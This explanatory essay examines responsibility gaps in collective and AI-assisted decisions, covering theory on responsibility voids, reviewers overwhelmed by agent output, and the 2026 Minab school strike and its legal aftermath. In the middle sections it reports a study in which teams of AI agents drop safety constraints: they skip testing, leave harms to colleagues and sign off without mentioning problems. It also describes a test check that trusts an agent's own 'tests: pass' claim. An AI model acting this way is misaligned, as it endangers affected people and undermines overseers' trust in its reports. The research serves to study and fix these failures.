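However, the theorem requires a responsible person for refusals as well as for strikes. A military that cares mainly about wrongful strikes could give every assessor a veto. Three people could then have stopped any given strike, and no one would need the power to order one alone. This would diffuse responsibility and probably block some justified strikes. Jiang and Naumov, who look only at responsibility for a specified bad outcome, find many non-trivial procedures with neither voids nor diffusion. But they also prove that no efficient general method exists for checking whether a procedure has these properties, so an organisation can't count on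 an audit to find every void in a large system.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when people decide one after another, any procedure that never makes two of them responsible must be an elected dictatorship, in which the group chooses one member to decide alone. With only two people, one must be the dictator from the start. The result doesn't apply to a majority vote by paper ballot, because everyone votes at once, but on a panel of three such a vote avoids making two members responsible only because it makes none of them responsible.

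Taking turns can help, because later participants know what earlier ones did. Suppose there are two factories, A and B, and pollution from either is enough to kill the fish. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible when they die. If A decides first and doesn't pollute, B becomes responsible for any deaths. If A pollutes, still no one is responsible, since B might have polluted anyway. In a similar example with three factories, *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) calls simultaneous decisions "probably the worst option" for enforcing individual responsibility.

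Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) assigns A second-order responsibility in that last case, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. A could have held back, which would have ensured that someone was responsible if the fish died. A more familiar example is a conference chair who never assigns a reviewer to a paper. Jiang and Naumov prove that if everyone acts once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at some level. A forum could similarly ask who could have set up the strike panel's vote so that somebody would have to answer for it.

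These results do not apply to every real decision. The theorem about voids fails once there is a third option, such as "maybe". It also needs adjusting when people lack information. If Alice holds out a long straw and a short one and Bob picks the wrong one, he could have avoided the outcome by picking the other straw, but he had no way of knowing that. Naumov and Tao argue that in such cases responsibility requires knowing how to prevent the outcome.

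### When approvals outrun understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers software teams in which AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person must approve each one. The reviewer has authority, which is the formal right to approve a change. But an overloaded reviewer may lack capacity, which is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has gone ahead and nobody had both authority and capacity.

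According to this argument, responsibility gets lost when agents produce decisions faster than a person can properly check them. While the reviewer can keep up, they understand the decisions they have authority to approve. As a company runs more agents in parallel, the queue grows but the reviewer's attention doesn't, so each decision gets less time. Past some point, which depends on the work, the reviewer stops examining the changes and relies on signals such as a green tick.

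The US campaign in Iran opened at a pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. As a rough illustration, ten reviewers working round the clock without breaks would have about 14 minutes for each target, and if a proper check took an hour, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

A reviewer with a veto could prevent every wrongful strike by refusing every target, so the strict test would make that reviewer responsible for any that occur. But the reviewer's job is to refuse only the bad targets, and 86 seconds per target may not be enough time to identify them.

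Romanchuk and Bondar think that more automated testing makes matters worse, because a green tick takes less time to read than the code. Each new test draws attention away from the code, and eventually reviewers stop routinely reading it. The tick may also mean very little. In one of their schematic examples, a program looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report but never checks that the agent ran any tests. If the software later fails, the reviewer can point to a test result that rests only on the agent's own claim.

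The approval record looks the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or glanced at a check mark. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) similarly argues that when a person overrides a model, the decision trace alone cannot show whether the override was substantive or ceremonial.

The responsibility vacuum depends on five conditions. Agents can produce more decisions than people can check, a person must formally approve each one, nobody owns whole batches of decisions, the organisation prefers speed to depth, and authority is tied to single decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out. An organisation can slow the agents down, make somebody answerable for a batch or a whole system, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results. They concede that the last option formalises the vacuum for individual decisions.

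They offer no data and say that the argument needs none. That is true of the claim that any fixed group of reviewers has some rate at which it can't cope, but showing that a particular organisation has reached that rate would take data. They also assume the sudden collapse they describe. A sensible reviewer might instead skim routine changes and save an hour for a risky one.

They also dismiss partial remedies too quickly. They say better tools and training would only move the threshold, but that may be enough for an organisation with a finite workload. A military that can strike a thousand targets in a day can probably find 125 reviewers. If it chooses not to, whoever made that choice can be held accountable.

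A system with a human on the loop may finish before the supervisor can step in. In that case, Burak Oktenli writes in a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Watching each step may not help, because a series of permissible steps can add up to a harmful action.

Oktenli wants a separate mechanism, outside the AI model, to hold any high-stakes action for a set period and cancel it unless a person approves. This would restore the commander's authority, but a commander facing a long queue could still approve actions without understanding them. Oktenli also says the answer is not to slow autonomy to human speed, yet this proposal would do that for the most serious actions. The delay seems worth accepting when the action is lethal and irreversible.

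### Agents that leave safety to the rest of the team

AI agents also neglect problems they could fix. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams met business goals better but were worse at following the rules for how the models should behave. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended to drop ethical constraints that applied to the whole.

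In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing five of Anthropic's Claude models, each working alone and as a team of nine copies. In the basic team, a project manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders could not message one another, but they could all run programs and edit files in a shared workspace.

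In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

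The other software task was to recommend 50 news articles, with a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the basic team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
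| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a company can't judge how safely a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers had a Claude model read the agents' transcripts and quote evidence for each behaviour it reported. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they found it. The researchers looked for agents that said a colleague should deal with the problem, argued that it did not need fixing, or noticed it and signed off without mentioning it. They call the overall pattern diffusion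 of responsibility, meaning that agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. Naumov and Tao use the term differently, for outcomes that several agents could each have prevented.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. In the news task they account for only 16%, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours.

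Many obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had coders review one another's work, told reviewers to focus on safety, and told every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. They also told coders to refer safety concerns to the manager. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat helped some models but not others.

In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety document at the start, and one coder served as safety lead with the authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points, to above the single agent's. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15. The document did not lead to more frequent testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' decisions more cautious.

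The combination worked less well on the news task, where it recovered about 8 points of a 12-point gap and the lead alone added less than 2 points. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised Claude Opus 4.1's ethics score above that of a single agent.

At least on the sepsis task, giving one agent both the duty and the power to act did more than telling everyone that they were responsible, which had little effect. This is close to Thompson's advice to name somebody in advance to find and fix an organisation's defects. An AI safety lead may prevent some failures and give investigators a place to start, but the people who set up the team still have the duty to explain. They will also find it harder to claim they could not have foreseen this sort of failure. The study covers only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety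 and business, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

### Is there a mathematical limit to accountability?

Tibebu (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, makes a much stronger claim. Once AI agents in certain groups become autonomous enough, no legitimate way to divide responsibility exists. Tibebu requires any division to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
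- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they were about to do and what they had observed.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is large enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. For example, a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, which advises a physician, whose response goes back to the diagnostic agent. Tibebu scores each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Only the lowest score in the loop counts.

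If the smallest such loop has n members, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for a loop of three. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so under attributability everyone else's share of the responsibility is zero. Tibebu argues that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy score. At a score of 0.7, each of the three members can therefore bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% that cannot be assigned to anyone. On this account, audits cannot help unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

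The model also assumes that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mix of what a human would want and what the agent prefers, that the loop settles into one stable pattern, and that the channels of influence stay fixed. The last assumption poorly fits agents that contact new partners mid-task.

The limit on foresight is the weakest step in the proof. People can sometimes predict the result of an agent's choice without being able to predict the choice itself. If nine out of ten things a trading agent might do would lose money, its supervisor can expect a loss with 90% confidence without knowing which one it will choose. A formula in the paper's appendix includes this background probability, but the main result leaves it out.

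The foreseeability condition is also too strict as an account of blame. A drunk driver might have a 1% chance of hitting someone on the way home. Under the condition, the driver could bear no more than 1% of the responsibility for a death, and the other 99% would be missing even though no AI was involved. Tibebu claims that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%.

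Even where the conditions hold, they do not guarantee that a person answers for anything, because Tibebu allows software to bear some of the responsibility. In the paper's hospital example, the loop contains two AI agents and one physician, with an autonomy score of 0.175, far below the threshold. But the physician can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so the software must bear some. The person who decided to deploy the agents is outside the loop and bears none, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would consider that person first.

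Nobody has shown that a real deployment exceeds the threshold. Tibebu's three worked examples are invented, and none exceeds it. A group of trading agents comes close, scoring 0.621 against a threshold of about 0.667. It crosses the threshold only when Tibebu increases the agents' autonomy. In another example, officials review AI advice that does not adapt to their responses, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. Tibebu also tested 3,000 simulated groups, but acknowledges that these tests check only the model's internal consistency.

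The formula also has the strange implication that adding members to a loop makes it easier to allocate all the responsibility, because the threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten. Anyone who has investigated a large organisation would expect the reverse. Even if the shares add up to full responsibility, each one may be too small for anybody to feel obliged to act on it.

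Tibebu's practical advice is more persuasive than the theorem. Designers can stop an agent from adapting to a reviewer's responses while the reviewer is still deciding. Otherwise the agent may adjust its proposal until the reviewer accepts it, making it hard to tell whose judgement the approval reflects.

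## What went wrong in the Minab school strike, and who has answered for it?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials familiar with the military's inquiry say that the target record was years out of date and that commanders passed over warnings about old intelligence. They disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so much of the public evidence comes from anonymous sources.

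### The strike and the death toll

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base. That morning, its staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were still there. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45, but in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a father recalls arriving at about 11:20 and waiting outside the door when the first missile hit.

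By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported, a preliminary military inquiry had found that US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base next door. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

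The number of missiles that struck the school itself is less clear. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while the father heard three or four large explosions. Both accounts could be right, because satellite images show damage to at least five buildings across the compound. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school.

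The death tolls differ too, partly because news organisations interpret an Iranian figure of 168 differently. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen gives it as the number of children killed, while the Associated Press gives it as the total. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a slightly lower total than the others but does not say who counted the dead.

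| Who produced the count | Killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 175, many of them children | The Washington Post |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Iranian state media | 168 in all | Associated Press |
| Airwars, a conflict-monitoring group in London | 157 identified, including 123 children; 157 to 168 in all | Associated Press |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes |
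| Not stated | 156, including 120 children | O'Connor |

Airwars' count deserves the most weight because its researchers spent months identifying victims by name. The UN mission's figures match it exactly, so the two may not be independent.

### How the school stayed in the target database

The school building used to be part of the base. *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that satellite images show a wall between the two by mid-2015 and murals on the school's outer walls by 2018. The New York Times reports that the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school also had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils.

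The US military's record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets, and each entry has an agency assigned to keep it current. The public does not know who was responsible for this entry, but one of the Post's sources thought it was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East. When the DIA's information is old, officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

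In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. These details come from press reports cited by 25 Democratic senators in a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The missing connection was part of a wider problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office had flagged long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

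The analyst deserves more blame if they knew that nobody choosing targets would see the note. Senator Kaine (2026) has asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. If no such procedures existed, the fault lies mainly with whoever ran the system. The later reviewers have less excuse if they looked at recent images, because the painted playground in them is hard to mistake for a naval facility.

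The Pentagon's "no-strike list" of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, is a separate safeguard that should have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped the updates. The cuts may explain why nobody fixed the list in time for the war, but not why nobody had fixed it earlier, since the school had been open for years before the cuts.

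### Warnings that commanders passed over

The school was probably a "deliberate target", the military's term for one that staff select in advance rather than find during the fighting. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure for such targets. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers requested this comparison for Minab. Reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to request it.

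Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether anyone started this check. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

CNN's reporting is the most damaging to the commanders. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If that is accurate, the commanders cannot easily plead ignorance. They may not have known there was a school in Minab, but Thompson's test requires only that they should have known this kind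 of mistake was probable.

Time pressure is a weak excuse for failing to check old target entries, because the United States and Israel chose when to begin the war. They had already spent "thousands of hours" building target lists, according to the Israeli military. A commander who needed another week to check old entries could have asked for it, or left the doubtful ones until later, even at the pace of this campaign. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, including a thousand on the opening day, more than twice the daily average for that period. Time pressure is a better excuse for errors in late additions. Planners added hundreds of sites in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

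Bloomberg reported in September that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike. Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's findings.

Somebody then approved the target. A three-star commander usually does this, though a sensitive target can go to someone more senior. In March the Post could not find out who had approved the school as a target, and no later account has named anyone.

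### What part did AI play?

The Maven Smart System was involved in the campaign from the planning stage. According to the Post, it suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it helped choose the weapons. The system also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Albergotti says scans and summarises documents. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. CSIS explains that "Maven" is also the name of a wider Pentagon programme that includes separate software for recognising objects in images, so an official who says that "Maven" was or wasn't at fault could mean either the Maven Smart System or the wider programme.

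In March, officials mostly played down the role of AI. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake, but officials, who suspected ordinary human error, told the Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site was not already on one.

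An earlier US airstrike that closely resembles Minab, but involved no AI, supports them. In 1999 the US hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the software the military was using. If a routine search could have found the school, someone should explain why a system built to combine many sources of intelligence did not run one. The article also relies partly on how the military normally handles such targets, and it appeared less than three weeks after the strike.

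Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists that took hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. According to Erfan, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists heavy reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines.

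These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI model misidentified the school as a naval building. People had entered that label in the database long before. This differs from the warehouse case, in which the agent did the searching itself. Maven could still have moved the incorrect entry from a database of thousands to a list for the first day, and staff could have checked it less carefully because Maven had recommended it. The officials who called the cause human error in March might accept all of this.

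Bloomberg's sources gave better evidence than the guesses of March because they were closer to the inquiry and spoke after investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike. But they were anonymous, and the military has a reason to put some of the blame on software. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI, overstates what the sources said. O'Connor likewise calls Minab an "AI-linked miscalculation" but cites only other media reports for the link.

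Palantir, which supplies Maven, told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The claim about the data is reasonable, since the DIA owns the database. The claim about deficiencies concerns how Palantir and the military divided the work. It fits badly with the report that staff thought Maven was checking. If both are true, nobody was checking, and the people who wrote the contract and trained the staff should explain why.

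The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike. He nonetheless said that the strike did not breach the company's rules on military use because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the decision. They are probably right, since Central Command says that humans always make the final decision and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack. But a person's approval does not show whether they had any reason for confidence apart from Maven's recommendation.

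The military almost certainly holds records that would narrow the dispute:

- **The entry's history in the target database** would show when the site became a target and who last reviewed it. If it was on the list for years, Maven did not find it.
- **Maven's logs** would show whether the system recommended the site, how highly it ranked it and which sources it drew on.
- **The screens that staff saw** matter most. CNN's sources describe warnings in the databases, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for Maven to raise one. If Maven displayed the warnings, people ignored them. If it dropped them on the way from the database to the screen, its design helped to hide the problem.
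- **Claude's inputs and outputs** would show whether it summarised anything about the site, and whether it left out the date or the 2019 note.
- **The approval file** would show who signed, how long they spent and whether anyone asked for vetting.

Even all of these would not quite prove that a slower process without Maven would have spared the school. To show that, investigators would need to check how often reviewers caught other outdated entries, with and without a recommendation from Maven. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its AI-assisted strikes cannot tell whether the tools make things better or worse.

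### The inquiry that nobody outside has seen

The military began a battle damage assessment, which it carries out after a strike in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and according to Cohen, analysts finished them within a week. The results indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, although Cohen's sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

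A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the inquiry needed to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. That reason has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the target data and would have been reviewing its own mistake. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead at once, and that the DIA's work could have served as evidence without deciding who was at fault.

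The sources suspected another motive. They said that leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat of what had happened a year earlier, when a third-stage assessment found that US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had done less damage than Trump claimed. The assessment angered the White House, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

The separate investigation is an administrative inquiry, not a criminal one, and is known as a 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it. The investigating officer usually takes sworn statements or interviews those involved, and the findings can be the basis for disciplinary action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation in early March. The military then appointed a general from outside the command to lead it, a step it usually takes to make an inquiry more independent. The military has not named the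 general.

That independence has limits. In April the general submitted a report to Central Command, whose own officers had created the target coordinates. The command has held it since. It also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The US official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years and had many layers. Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That may explain some of the delay, but it doesn't explain why Congress could not see the general's version in the meantime.

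Senators have tried to make the Pentagon release its investigation of the Minab strike. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would stop Hegseth's office from spending more than a quarter of its travel budget until it handed over that investigation and several others. WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* notes that senators from both parties backed the provision. On 13 July the 25 Democratic senators gave the Pentagon a week to finalise the investigation, brief members, and send Congress the full text, a public version and a plan to prevent a recurrence. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing. Eleven days later Kaine asked who else still had to sign off the report, with a deadline of 14 August.

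Congress is what Bovens calls a forum, and it has asked questions but received no account. Service members have explained themselves to investigators, but the public has seen no judgement or consequences. Several people apparently had the information or the authority to stop the strike, and their names are probably in the report. A senior official could publish it without first working out how a learning machine makes its choices, so the reason for the lack of accountability isn't the one Matthias had in mind.

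The military moved faster after a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, when the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Hegseth has said the Minab report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* records that when reporters asked Trump in June whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty". He later told Fox News he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

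In October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth, asking him to give a release date for the report by 26 October. Two days after Crow's letter, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. By early December, there was no public sign that it had released them or that anyone had been disciplined over the strike.

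## Who answers in law for a military attack shaped by AI?

A state can break the laws of war through carelessness, but a person usually commits a war crime only by acting deliberately or, on some readings, recklessly. In the Minab attack, officers struck a building that a database wrongly listed as military, apparently without checking whether the entry was still correct. Much of the public evidence falls near the boundary between carelessness and recklessness, so the state could be legally responsible even if no individual committed a war crime.

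| Who might answer | What a claimant or prosecutor must show | Is carelessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke a rule of war | Yes, if they skipped a feasible check |
| An individual, under the Rome Statute | Intent and knowledge | No |
| A military commander, for subordinates' crimes | The commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act | Only if a subordinate committed a crime |
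| A US service member, for dereliction | The person neglected a duty they knew or should have known about | Yes |
| A contractor, in a US court | Its faulty product or work caused the harm | Often not, because of special defences |

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts the duty of precaution as customary law, as Kumar explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026).

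What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so an officer under fire may have to rely on an old map. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* doubts that this allowance covers the Minab attack, because the target was a fixed site and unclassified satellite images showed a school. Under US doctrine, targeting officers should also review all sources of intelligence before they accept a label inherited from a database. A military lawyer reviews the target too, but is unlikely to find the error if working from the same outdated file.

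The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires officers to judge in good faith on the information available to them, and it does not treat poor military judgement as a breach by itself. This protects a junior officer with a misleading file more than it protects a headquarters that could have ordered new images. Kumar cites commentators who think the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command, because a senior commander can do more to obtain it.

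Using AI does not transfer this duty to the software. Marta Bo's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) points out that planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that such platforms can flag how recent the data are. If planners fed the system old data or set it up badly, Bo would count that as a separate breach of the duty of precaution. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven "laundered" the old label by making it look like the result of fresh analysis. Nobody outside the military can yet say whether either happened.

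### The state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. Intent matters only if the obligation requires it. Iran would therefore not need to prove who overlooked the 2019 note about the school or what Maven recommended.

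The United States could still argue about which obligation it broke. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, and the school wasn't one. But the US military interprets the principle as allowing an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. That exception is hard to apply to a mistake that a basic check would have caught, and Just Security treats the failure to verify as a separate breach.

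A state that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation. The United States has often made "ex gratia" payments, which are made without admitting wrongdoing. Victims have few ways to demand more. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, and the US law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. State responsibility is the easiest kind to establish at Minab, but no court is well placed to enforce it.

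### Can a reckless mistake be a war crime?

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime. The UN Human Rights Council had created the mission to investigate Tehran's crackdown on protesters, and the same report found that Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Both facts make it harder to dismiss the mission as sympathetic to Iran.

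The mission ruled out a stray missile, writing that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", as quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). That finding doesn't establish that US officers knew the building was a school. In a passage quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission cites civil society groups that considered failed verification, including the use of outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. The mission still called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and held that the US acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

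The mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, although the cruise missile hit the building it was aimed at. In law, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective. By the mission's reasoning, precise aim does not satisfy this definition if nobody has made sure that the building is military.

Just Security had reached a different conclusion, based on the preliminary evidence. It applied Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. For an attack on a civilian building, the accused must have meant to attack it and known the facts that made it civilian. An officer who sincerely believed the school was a naval facility did not know those facts, so even a grossly negligent mistake would not meet this test.

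The two analyses agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over the law. To support the mission's approach, Kumar cites the Red Cross's study of customary law, which counts reckless acts as wilful, and a 2003 judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, agrees that international tribunals have accepted recklessness, "but only in specific, limited conditions". The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, so the same evidence could support a charge before one court but not another.

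A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime under either approach. Bo argues that it can be evidence of one, and that the errors at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. That goes too far, because an obvious error may only show that nobody checked. Recklessness usually means that a person knew of a serious risk and took it without justification, so a prosecutor would need to show what particular officers knew.

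CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence is the best public evidence of such awareness. If a warning was attached to the Minab entry and the approving commander saw it, the case for recklessness is strong. A general notice that intelligence on some Iranian targets was out of date would be weaker evidence, though an officer who read it and then approved hundreds of unchecked targets would still have to explain why.

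The mission could not settle this from outside. In a speech recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), its chair told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and that further investigation was needed. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The mission wrote that "the US" acted recklessly, but a country has no state of mind, so a court would have to find recklessness in a named person.

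It is not clear which court that would be. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The court could act if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, but the United States can veto a referral. A prosecution in an American court would have to satisfy the federal war crimes statute, which covers murder and other intentional harm but excludes collateral damage.

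### Commanders and staff

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known that those forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them, so carelessness can be enough. Just Security doubts that Article 28 would apply here, on the grounds that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the statute's test for civilian superiors.

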